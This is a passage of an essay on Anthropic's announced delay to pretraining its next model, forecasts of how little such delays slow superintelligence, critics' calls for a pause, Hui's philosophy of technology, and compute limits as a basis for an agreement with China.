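On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more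 than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

This figure mostly shows how little Anthropic gave up, since the delay stops one training run while the company's other research continues. It is not evidence that nobody can change the pace. Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making AI more capable. This wait has more effect because it recurs with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence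 by 37 days, and that the longer wait Amodei proposed for the whole industry would delay it by about four months. The delays are limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are not independent of Lifland's, because they come from the same project's model of AI progress.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants a pause instead. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build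 AI first".

Amodei's position illustrates Hui's point very well. He wants to slow down, but how far he will go depends on how far behind China is. Yet he and his critics are also arguing about what people should do, giving dates and estimates, and none of them treats the outcome as settled. Hui's own remedy is harder to assess. In *Machine and Sovereignty* he follows Bergson in looking for a countertendency that would return machines to the service of life, which he says is very different from introducing more regulations. He doesn't say how long this would take, which matters if Lifland's forecasts are even roughly right.

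An agreement with China would also be easier to enforce while there is only one line of technology. Lifland's group favours limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors would know what to count when checking these limits, because both countries train similar models on similar chips. If Zhu's crow or a spiking network began to work as well with a fraction of the hardware, inspectors could no longer judge a country's AI progress by the computing power it used.
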